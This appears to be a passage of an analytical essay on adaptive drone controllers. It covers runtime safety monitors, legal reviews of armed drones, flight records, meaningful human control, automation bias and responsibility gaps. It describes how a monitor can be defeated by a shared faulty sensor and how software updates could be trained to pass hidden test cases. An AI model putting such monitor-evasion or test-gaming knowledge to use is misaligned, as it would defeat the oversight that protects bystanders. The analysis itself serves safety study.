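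A version of this idea already protects human pilots, with the pilot as the unverified function. ASTM gives the example of the system on US Air Force F-16s that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

A monitor and backup can greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a drone is safe. Suppose the complex controller flies toward a building on 1 flight in 1,000, and the monitor or the backup fails in 1 of every 1,000 such emergencies. If these failures are independent, the drone hits a building on 1 flight in a million. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take 3 million flights. Testing the two failure rates separately could take only 3,000 flights and 3,000 staged emergencies, although confidence in the combined estimate would be somewhat lower than 95%.

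The complex controller also becomes easier to update. According to ASTM, upgrades after certification should need only minimal changes to the approval. This is sensible as long as the monitor covers the relevant danger. The standard's claims apply only to situations that at least one monitor can detect and at least one backup can handle. For example, a monitor that keeps the drone away from buildings would not stop new software from dropping a parcel on someone.

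### When the monitor's assumptions fail

The calculation above assumed that the monitor has the drone's correct position. Suppose the monitor and the complex controller both rely on the same satellite receiver, which reports the drone 20 metres farther from the building than it really is. The complex controller keeps flying because the reported distance leaves plenty of room. The monitor switches at a reported distance of 31.5 metres, which looks correct in the log, but the real distance is only 11.5 metres. The drone covers 6 metres before it starts to brake and hits the building at 13 metres a second.

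Even a small overlap between the drone's failures and the monitor's makes the estimated collision rate far too low. If 1 in 100 dangerous approaches comes from a sensor error that also stops the monitor from detecting the danger, the drone hits a building about 11 times in a million flights instead of once.

ASTM requires the input manager to check all data for consistency, for example by comparing independently measured quantities with a model of how the aircraft moves. This would catch a position that jumps by 20 metres in a tenth of a second, but an error that grows by 20 centimetres a second would reach 20 metres in 100 seconds without a sudden jump. To catch that error, the monitor needs a second source that does not fail for the same reason, such as a laser rangefinder that measures the distance to the building directly. A second satellite receiver would help little, because jamming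 or false signals could affect both receivers.

Adaptation can also undermine the monitor even when every sensor works properly. A drone brakes by leaning back. With all four rotors at 60% effectiveness, the weakened parcel drone from the hover example can brake at only about 4.3 metres per second squared without losing height, but the threshold is based on 5. With the full 3 metres of position error, the drone would hit the building at nearly 6 metres per second. The monitor should therefore use the current hover command to calculate how hard the drone can still brake, which would move the threshold out to about 35 metres in this case. ASTM allows thresholds to change in flight but cautions that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

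Severe damage is harder to deal with. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby compares the monitored limit to a guardrail that keeps an untrusted controller within a region where a certified one can take over. If the aircraft is damaged, the guardrail must be removed, because the certified controller was built for an intact aircraft. A person or an automatic switch must then decide when to remove it, and Rushby considers such a switch impossible to certify. For example, if a quadrotor loses a rotor and its only verified backup controller needs all four, handing over to that backup will crash the drone. The developer can verify a second backup for three rotors, but must then also verify the software that determines how many rotors still work.

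### Legal review of new weapons

Armed drones need a legal assessment as well as a technical one. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty also applies to a state that buys a drone abroad, so the buyer cannot simply rely on the seller's review.

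More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not, so they have no treaty obligation under Article 36. The United States still reviews new weapons under its own rules. The ICRC has argued that all states should conduct reviews, since a state that never examines its weapons can hardly be sure that it uses only lawful ones.

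A reviewer assessing a rifle can largely leave it to the soldier to tell combatants from civilians. But if a drone selects targets, part of that judgement depends on its software, so the reviewer needs evidence about how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, and in what conditions. Even if the software classifies 3,000 independent images from summer in one region without a mistake, its error rate there could still be 1 in 1,000, and the result proves very little about how it would perform in winter somewhere else.

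Article 36 does not mention updates. The ICRC's 2006 guidance extends reviews to existing weapons if a modification alters their function. Under this test, adding a new type of target would clearly require a review, while slightly adjusting the motor gains would not. Retraining the recognition software is harder to classify. Suppose the old version detects 80% of military trucks and wrongly flags 6 of 3,000 civilian ones, while the new version detects 90% but wrongly flags 60 of the 3,000. The software's function is the same, yet it is ten times as likely to mistake a civilian truck for a target.

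A test based on effects, like the one the United Kingdom proposed in Geneva, would catch this change, but nobody knows the effects before testing the new version. A workable procedure would be to run every update on a fixed set of test cases and require a full review if the errors rise above an agreed level. The developers should not have access to these cases, because they could train the software to pass them.

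A weapon that learns during use is harder to review, since no lawyer can review it between attacks. The state could review the learning rule and its limits instead of each result. This seems reasonable for flight control, for the same reason that bounds work there. It would be hard to defend for target recognition, because lawyers usually assess the normal use they expect at the time of the review. If the software can learn new targets, the reviewer doesn't know what normal use will be.

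Even a careful review may do little to make the armed forces accountable to outsiders, because Article 36 does not require a state to publish the result. Few states are known to conduct reviews systematically.

### Records for reconstructing an adaptive flight

An accident investigator has to find out what a drone did, not just what it was approved to do. If the drone has a fixed controller, the software version and sensor data may be enough. If the controller adapts, the investigator also needs to know how it had changed by the time of the accident.

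| Record | What to save | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | The exact version of every program and model, with all settings at takeoff | Whether the drone flew in its approved configuration |
| Sensor data | Raw readings with times and estimates of their accuracy | Whether the software had a correct picture of the situation |
| Changing parameters | Learned values at takeoff and every later change | When and how the controller moved away from its starting values |
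| Mode switches | The time, the old and new mode, and the value that triggered the switch | Whether the monitor or a self-healing function stepped in, and why |
| Human commands | What each person ordered, when the drone received it and whether it complied | Which decisions came from a person |
| Warnings shown | When the software raised each warning, when it appeared on a screen and whether anyone acknowledged it | What the operator could have known |

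The changing parameters are what a conventional flight log is most likely to leave out. They take up too little storage to justify omitting them. Saving 76 numbers 100 times a second, at 4 bytes each, takes about 55 megabytes for a half-hour flight. Camera video can easily take twenty times as much.

Saving the parameters is safer than relying on an investigator to recalculate them from the starting values, the sensor data and the software. Recalculation works only if the software behaves identically when it runs a second time. Nguyen mentions neural networks that start with random weights as one source of unpredictability. Small differences in the order of calculations can also add up over thousands of steps. The investigator can use the second run to check the saved parameters.

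Warnings need particular care because a log often records only that the software raised one. Suppose the drone detects a weak motor at 14:02:10 and crashes at 14:02:45, but a radio delay keeps the warning from reaching the pilot's screen until 14:02:50. The drone's log alone would make it look as if the pilot ignored the warning for 35 seconds. The ground station's log would show that the warning arrived after the crash, but only if the two clocks agree. If the ground station's clock is 10 seconds behind, its log places the warning at 14:02:40, and the pilot appears to have had 5 seconds to react.

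EASA wants organisations to keep traceable records that support oversight and investigations, according to Halldale. Whether such records survive on a drone that returns or crashes in a field depends mainly on its design. An armed drone that explodes on its target destroys whatever it has stored on board, and jamming may prevent it from sending any data back. The operator can still save a complete copy of the software, the learned values and the mission limits before launch, but would have no record of what the drone changed after it lost contact.

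## Human control over a drone that adapts

A complete flight log helps only after an accident. To prevent one, somebody has to notice the problem during the flight or decide beforehand how the drone should respond. In the debate on autonomous weapons, this demand is called "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign organisation Article 36 helped to establish. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle before anyone had worked out in detail what it required.

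### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system tracks them if it would behave differently were the reasons or the facts different. For example, one piece of software reliably told photographs of wolves from those of huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it did not track the difference between the animals.

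Suppose a delivery company does not want its drones to hover over people with less than 20% of their thrust in reserve. If a drone makes a delivery with 45% in reserve but would also have made it with 8%, its behaviour does not depend on the company's reason. The drone fails the tracking condition even on flights where it happens to do what the company wants. A developer can check for this in simulation by weakening the motors.

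*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on a later refinement of tracking that distinguishes proximal from distal reasons. Proximal reasons concern the next action, such as braking now, while distal reasons are the plans and values behind the whole trip, such as arriving safely rather than quickly. Adaptive flight control serves proximal reasons. It can hold a drone precisely above a doorstep even if nothing in the software represents why care is needed there.

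Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and the effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon for which nobody meets this condition. The programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

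A delivery drone could end up in the same position. Its developer knows that the controller hides motor wear but assumes the operating company inspects the motors. The company's staff know they are responsible for the flight, but they take level flight as proof that the motors are sound.

Meaningful control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, and is culpable because of that control.

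### Intervention, planning and command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines meaningful human control more narrowly, as supervision by an operator who can see what the system is doing and step in. On this view, control fails when the operator cannot understand the situation and act in time.

Commanders can also exercise control when they plan and deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that a weapon can remain under control with no operator involved at the moment of attack if commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launching it. They reply that following a procedure does not ensure that a commander understands the weapon. The commander would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, the risk that the enemy tampers with its software, and whether staff could switch it off immediately.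 With an adaptive drone, the commander would also have to judge how it might change on the way to its target.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". Their model is mission command, used in many Western armies, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant supervision depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Command fails if the machine acts outside the commander's intent, or if the commander gives it a task without knowing what it can do.

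| Account | What counts as failure | Example with the weak motors |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The drone's behaviour does not depend on the relevant human reasons | It would make the delivery with a reserve of 45% or 8% |
| Tracing | Nobody understands both the drone and their own responsibility | The developer knows about the masking, while only the operating company feels responsible |
| Power to intervene | Nobody can understand and stop the problem in time | The alarm sounds when the drone is already sinking |
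| Planning and deployment | Someone skips or mishandles a step before launch | Nobody sets a minimum reserve |
| Meaningful human command | The drone leaves the commander's intent or limits | The order was to protect bystanders, but the drone keeps hovering above one |

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional ground vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and orders the vehicle to notify him, with a recommendation, if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

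They present this as mission command working well, but the order is ambiguous. The commander's wording makes 5% the point at which the vehicle must report, but the story later treats it as a limit that the vehicle may not exceed on its own. If 5% was only a reporting point, the vehicle did as it was told, apart from the failed message, but if it was a limit, the vehicle overrode its orders. The commander's approval doesn't settle which reading is right, because it came after the vehicle had left the route. If the soldier had died on the detour, the inquiry would have depended on what the order meant.

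One more sentence in the order, on what to do if no reply came, would have prevented the problem. A drone needs this instruction even more than a ground vehicle does, because it can't park while it waits, and hovering drains its battery.

### When the alarm comes late

A person who supervises a drone needs situational awareness. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling fleets of drones, uses a common definition with three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Adaptation can interfere with all three. It masks the early signs of a fault, so the pilot may have little time to understand the problem once an alarm sounds.

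If a pilot needs 8 seconds to notice and understand an alarm, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 160 metres before the pilot acts. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 40 metres, so the alarm has to come at least 200 metres before an obstacle.

The 8 seconds are an assumption, and real times vary widely. Much of the evidence comes from cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. One meta-analysis it discusses found a mean of 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 20 metres a second, those times correspond to distances of 14 to almost 400 metres. The distribution also has a long tail of slow responses, so a system that allows only the average time gives a considerable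 share of drivers too little. These studies also measure only the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which may be well before the driver has the situation under control.

In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, a complicated situation slowed people down more than a distraction did. Young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations. A phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.18 seconds. This is worrying for adaptive drones, because their software handles the simple problems and leaves the complicated ones to the pilot. Drone pilots may also be slower than drivers, since they watch a screen over a delayed link and cannot feel the aircraft move.

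Adaptation also makes the drone's behaviour harder to anticipate, because the drone may no longer fly as it did when the pilot gained experience with it. Suppose a pilot has learned from hundreds of flights that the parcel drone can stop within 24 metres when flying at 15 metres a second. With all four rotors at 60% effectiveness, it needs about 26 metres. If the pilot relies on that experience and starts braking 24 metres from a wall, the drone hits the wall at about 4 metres a second.

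### Trusting what the software reports

A drone's report that it has compensated for a fault and can continue can be misleading even if it arrives in time, so the pilot has to decide whether to believe it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automation, can lead the pilot to follow bad advice or fail to act because no alarm went off.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

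The cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%, a small difference by the usual standards (Cohen's h of about 0.18). The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% and 23%, so the ratio between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. The cadets were almost twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but the description made practically no difference to the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could have checked the answer themselves, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

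Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people to trust such systems to the right degree. But the cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the public managed 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the raw switching rates do not adjust for this. The study therefore supports training drone pilots to judge the aircraft's condition for themselves at least as much as it supports teaching them about AI.

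*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, so professional pilots may do better than the laboratory figures suggest.

However, Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An adaptive drone that flies smoothly for months could encourage similar overreliance, because its pilot rarely sees it have trouble.

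### How many drones can one person supervise?

Supervision gets harder still when one person watches several drones. Suppose each drone flies unattended for T seconds between interventions, and each intervention takes t seconds. While one drone flies unattended, the person can attend to T/t others, so the greatest number is

N = T/t + 1

If each drone can operate for 50 seconds between interventions and each intervention takes 10 seconds, one person can manage about six drones. If each intervention takes 30 seconds, the estimate falls to 2.7, so the person can manage only two. Researchers call this estimate fan-out.

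Adaptation affects both numbers. If it doubles the unattended time to 100 seconds and each intervention still takes 10 seconds, the same person could manage eleven drones. But if each intervention takes 30 seconds, because the person has to work out what the software has changed, that person could manage only four. A company that counted only how rarely its drones needed help would overestimate how many its staff could supervise.

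The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. A swarm that loses one of its six members may give new tasks to the other five at once. If the person needs 10 seconds to check each change, the check on the fifth drone starts after 40 seconds. At 20 metres a second, that drone has by then flown 800 metres under an unchecked plan.

According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering and operations, American civil rules require a waiver for one person to pilot more than one small drone at a time. In field trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised 100 robots of different types, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. If each intervention took 10 seconds, each robot would have to manage by itself for 16.5 minutes while the person attended to the other 99.

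Losing drones may not make a swarm easier to supervise. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested this in two online studies, described in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. In one, 16 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 20 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they generally rated their workload at least as high as when its size had not changed, and their accuracy was much the same.

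The other study tested larger changes, with 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next and rose when it shrank by eight. The lingering workload disappeared with changes of this size, perhaps because participants approached the task afresh.

The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, and with so few participants the pattern is only suggestive. Naming a colour is also much simpler than diagnosing a fault or reassigning a search area. Still, the results are a reason not to give operators extra work as soon as their swarm loses one or two drones.

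### Displays, limits and abort commands

Designers can give the pilot more time by displaying the remaining margin. Suppose the parcel drone's motors lose one percentage point of effectiveness per minute. An alarm at a hover command of 80% would go off about 14 minutes before the drone became unable to hold its height. An alarm that sounds only once the drone sinks would leave the pilot only seconds.

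This works only if the operator's screen shows the margin. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) stresses that the interface has already filtered and ranked the information operators see. Longo warns that operators may remain formally responsible while losing the practical conditions for interrupting the system.

However, designers should not turn every small loss of margin into an alarm. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers can mistake very early takeover requests for false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to show the margin all the time and sound an alarm only when the pilot has a decision to make.

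The software should also announce when it reconfigures the drone. It should report, for example, that the drone can no longer control its heading, needs 60 metres to stop, and will land in the car park in 40 seconds unless the pilot chooses another place. This is more useful than "Rotor 2 failed", which is accurate but leaves the pilot to work out the consequences. In a swarm, one message should cover the whole redistribution of tasks, because separate messages would compete for the pilot's attention.

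Limits on area and time work without a radio link or human attention. They also make tracking easier, since the software has fewer kinds of situation to respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about self-driving cars. If a car handles pedestrians badly, a city can keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. The equivalent for drones would be a delivery route over a river instead of a shopping street. But such limits cannot protect the people who remain inside the area.

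An operator can abort a drone's attack only if the communication link works and there is enough time. An armed drone flying at 20 metres a second reaches a target 100 metres away in 5 seconds, so an operator who needs 8 seconds to understand that the target is wrong cannot stop it.

The command must also suit the drone's current condition. "Return home" may be the safest command for an undamaged drone, but it may be dangerous if the drone is flying on three rotors and has 5 kilometres to go. The software should therefore check which ways of stopping are still available and show the pilot only those.

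### Oversight before and after the flight

Sometimes nobody can reach the drone. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) presents a framework designed for this situation. The framework divides oversight into three layers (the technical system, the people who work with it, and the institutions that supervise them) and examines each layer before, during and after deployment. It shows two gaps during deployment: no institution oversees the system, and the people who would normally exercise ongoing control have handed that control to the machine.

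To fill these gaps, Verdiesen and colleagues use a method called Glass Box. People start with a value, such as lawfulness, and translate it into norms, such as staying out of restricted airspace. They then turn each norm into a requirement that someone can check without knowing how the drone's software works, such as a flight path that does not cross a particular zone. After the flight, someone checks what the drone and its operators did against these requirements. A violation leads to a review, in which a forum can hold people to account, and the results shape the requirements for the next mission.

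They apply the method to an unarmed military surveillance drone, using existing norms from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Before the flight, staff check that they have a map and that the weather is suitable. They then confirm the boundaries of the area of operations, a restricted zone, and a zone where the enemy may use electronic warfare. If anything is missing, the procedure loops back until someone supplies it. The staff then calculate the flight path, obtain approval and request a drone. After it lands, they compare the actual path with the planned one and the three zones, and note any violation in a debrief report.

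Verdiesen and colleagues modelled this procedure as a Coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from one state to the next as staff complete each step. They call the model a toy example. The procedure's main strength is that an operator can carry out the checks even if the manufacturer keeps the software secret.

For an adaptive drone, however, checking that the flight path was correct is not enough. A drone whose controller had compensated for badly worn motors throughout the flight would pass this check, and in the model it would then return to the pool for its next mission. Adding a requirement about the highest hover command during the flight would catch this. Jamming creates another problem, because the recorded path is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its position. The staff would need independent evidence of where the drone flew, such as images of landmarks.

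The framework also does not close the gap during the flight. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can detect a violation or intervene until the drone returns.

### Does human control defeat the purpose of autonomy?

People use autonomous drones so that they do not have to make every decision themselves. This purpose leads to an objection to human oversight, which Baum and colleagues describe for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. If a person reviews every action, the autonomy is pointless, but if they review only overall patterns, they will notice some harms too late.

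People can control a drone without constantly intervening, although the objection is right about stabilisation. Baum and colleagues propose that people set rules, constraints and escalation conditions before the system starts. The system then acts by itself and calls on a person when it meets one of the conditions. Afterwards, people inspect what happened and revise the rules. The argument is philosophical, and its main example is an AI secretary that handles a researcher's correspondence, so it does not show how well the approach would work with drones.

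For an adaptive drone, a rule that alerts the pilot based on the hover command works much better than one based on height error. The adaptive controller keeps the height error small until the motors reach their limit, so a rule triggered when the drone strays half a metre from its intended height would not alert the pilot until then.

The thresholds also determine how much work the supervisor has. If one person supervises 20 drones and each call takes 10 seconds, each drone can call at most once every 200 seconds, even if the calls never coincide. If the drones call more often, the company has to hire more supervisors or accept that some calls go unanswered.

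The objection is weaker for the decision to attack. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist that a person make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. A drone that flies for half an hour and strikes once would need only one such decision, which would take little of anyone's attention. The requirement is a much greater military disadvantage if jamming cuts the link before the drone reaches its target, because the drone would then have to turn back.

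## The argument that nobody is responsible, and the replies

A jammed drone that flies on instead of turning back may kill someone whom no person chose as a target. Nobody was steering it at the time, so it can seem that nobody is responsible for the death. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines of all kinds will cause harms like this. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Their shared reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

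1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. For some harms that a learning machine causes, no person had this control or foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot be morally responsible.
4. So for these harms, nobody is morally responsible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject a premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems to.

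Nobody is responsible for a landslide, so the lack of a responsible person does not always count as a gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, proposes a test for when it does. There is a gap if nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would be. The machine must be able to act but not be a moral agent. He concedes that the test also seems to cover harm done by animals, and he hesitates to call such gaps a problem in themselves.

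### The lift and the killer robot

Matthias begins with how responsibility normally passes from a machine's maker to its user. The manual describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it can predict the result and accepts responsibility for it. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

A manual cannot describe behaviour that a machine learns after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it will inevitably make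 some errors, and no programmer can remove them.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It acts for its own reasons, perhaps to save the cost of guarding prisoners. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, and its choices may reflect what it has learned since they programmed it. The commander accepted a risk by launching it, as an artillery officer does when firing a shell that may land off target. Sparrow thinks that accepting this risk may be enough to make the commander responsible if the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if it really chooses its own targets, the commander would have to answer for decisions he did not control. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act beyond their commanders' control but are too young to bear the blame.

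Matthias, who treats moral and legal responsibility together, thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines, so he wants both moral practice and the law to change. Sparrow, by contrast, argues that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He allows for accidents but considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

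Sparrow and Matthias also write about different machines. Sparrow is concerned with future weapons that form their own goals, and he regards existing autonomous weapons as comparable to other long-range weapons. A drone that raises its control gains or follows the wrong truck has no goals of its own, so by his standard the commander remains responsible. Matthias's argument requires only that the machine learn during use, so it could apply to drones already flying. It applies less clearly if the developer froze the model before deployment, although Matthias also worries that nobody can read what a trained network has stored.

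Hardly anyone thinks that today's drones could themselves be responsible. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we could punish them, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. Grounding an adaptive drone may prevent another crash, but it does not punish anyone. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the view that future military robots could be blameworthy, but it does not count a cruise missile's autonomy as enough. An adaptive drone is much closer to the missile than to the aircraft Sparrow imagines.

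### Harm that is foreseeable in kind

The dispute is mainly about whether people lack control and foresight. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses a statistical answer. He says that even if we know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a given lift will make no errors.

People can still use statistics to estimate the risk they are accepting. Suppose a company makes 100 deliveries a day and each flight has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing. Nobody can say which flight will crash, but the chance of at least one crash within a year is 97%. The company can't claim that a crash was unforeseeable merely because it didn't know when or where it would happen.

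Himmelreich builds an account of control on this idea. He says a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur in those situations without the order. Suppose a commander tells a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and bombs them. The commander did not control this bombing, because in a similar situation the drone might have attacked something else or nothing at all. But he did control whether a drone that might bomb the wrong people was in the air. Himmelreich calls the bombing a particular outcome and the wider range of possible results a probabilistic outcome.

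In one of Himmelreich's examples, a killer starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. A commander usually has better intentions, so Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue example. The head of a rescue team sends rangers to an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is risky, and both the climber and a ranger die. The team head may have done nothing wrong, but must still answer for the decision to take the risk.

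Matthias acknowledges that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, but he calls that "a different point". For an adaptive drone it seems to be the main point, because selling and launching the drone are the acts that people control.

A drawback of Himmelreich's answer is that the commander is responsible for taking a risk but not, strictly speaking, for the deaths. If two commanders launch identical drones on identical missions and only one drone kills a civilian, both commanders are responsible for the same thing. The civilian's family may find that hard to accept. Himmelreich points out that other theories avoid this result. Some philosophers believe in moral luck, the idea that people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Others trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as most of us do with a driver who was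 too drunk to brake.

The account also does not say how unlikely a harm can be and still count as part of the risk someone took. Himmelreich argues that every commander knows mistakes can happen and that military testing will show how often. This argument works well for mistakes the tests measured. A commander who knows that the software misidentifies 1 truck in 1,000 has accepted that risk. If the software keeps learning and starts to misidentify ambulances, that figure no longer describes the risk he took. He may be responsible for launching a weapon that nobody could test properly, but that is a different and perhaps more serious charge.

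### Could a gap be harmless, or even welcome?

Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps may exist but thinks we need not worry much about them. He argues that people whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm are to blame, however autonomous the machine was, so a gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes this argument in order to dispute it.

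Champagne replies that the term "responsibility gap" implies a problem, because we speak of a gap only if responsibility is missing where it ought to exist. A responsibility gap that troubles nobody would be like a calamity that troubles nobody. This shows that a gap is bad in at least one respect. Königs could accept that and still think the benefits of, say, drones that bring blood to remote hospitals in time far outweigh it.

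Champagne also objects that engineers cannot foresee or limit what an autonomous agent does, so they cannot be negligent about it. He uses "autonomy" in a strict sense, close to free will, and says that nobody has yet built such robots. Matthias's lift has no free will either, so the gap it was supposed to illustrate must have another source. The objection fails for an adaptive flight controller because the developer chooses the rule that changes the gains and how far they may change. Foreseeing and limiting the controller's behaviour is ordinary engineering work, even if it is sometimes done badly.

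The philosopher John Danaher has written on both sides of this question. In 2016 he described a "retribution gap", which Himmelreich summarises as people wanting to punish someone for a harm but finding nobody who deserves it. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argued that some gaps are welcome. He reasoned that when every option wrongs somebody, letting a machine choose can spare people part of the burden.

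Suppose a drone has lost a rotor and can reach only a busy road or a playground. If the software picks the road, no pilot has to live with having chosen who might die, but a developer must have made that choice in advance by ranking roads and playgrounds. The developer has time to consult other people and can publish the ranking, whereas a pilot would have a few seconds to decide. This seems a good reason to let the software choose, although it gives the developer more responsibility rather than leaving nobody responsible.

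### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, consider the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and a distraction, and prefer to look for control gaps. A control gap exists when the causal control an agent exercises does not match the moral control it should have or imitate. For example, a drone has a control gap if it hovers precisely above a doorstep but its software does not represent why care is needed there.

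Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose four ways to close control gaps: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful control, safety engineering, and social control. An alarm that sounds when the drone runs short of thrust would be safety engineering. A considerable advantage is that people can look for such gaps before anyone is hurt. However, the woman the drone injures will still want to know whose job it was to close the gap.

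Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, challenges the first premise. He understands responsibility as owing an answer rather than deserving blame. Under what he calls strict moral answerability, a person owes an answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they fully met that obligation.

His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them a reply, even if he can truthfully say only that he did his best. Unlike a defendant under strict liability, he can avert blame by showing that he was careful.

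Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver had reason to keep the child safe, and since he can no longer do that, answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases and admits that the argument is not conclusive.

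Many people involved with an autonomous vehicle, including engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users, have an obligation to guard against accidents. If the vehicle kills someone, Kiener therefore expects many people to be responsible, rather than nobody. This is convincing for a delivery drone, because anyone who flies one has some duty to protect the people below. But if "responsible" means "to blame", the reply doesn't address the premise about control. The victim's family might receive explanations from ten people and still have nobody to blame, because all ten did their best.

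Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, link this kind of answerability to an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This applies to a company that could have set a minimum thrust reserve, but less clearly to a pilot who took control one minute before the drone fell and had no such opportunity.

People can also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever military robots do. Champagne reports that Kiener has also defended taking responsibility after the fact. A general who had promised to resign if a drone killed civilians would have a strong incentive to demand good tests before it was used. This solution is weak because nobody has to volunteer, and blaming a volunteer could let a careless developer off too lightly.

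### Four gaps instead of one

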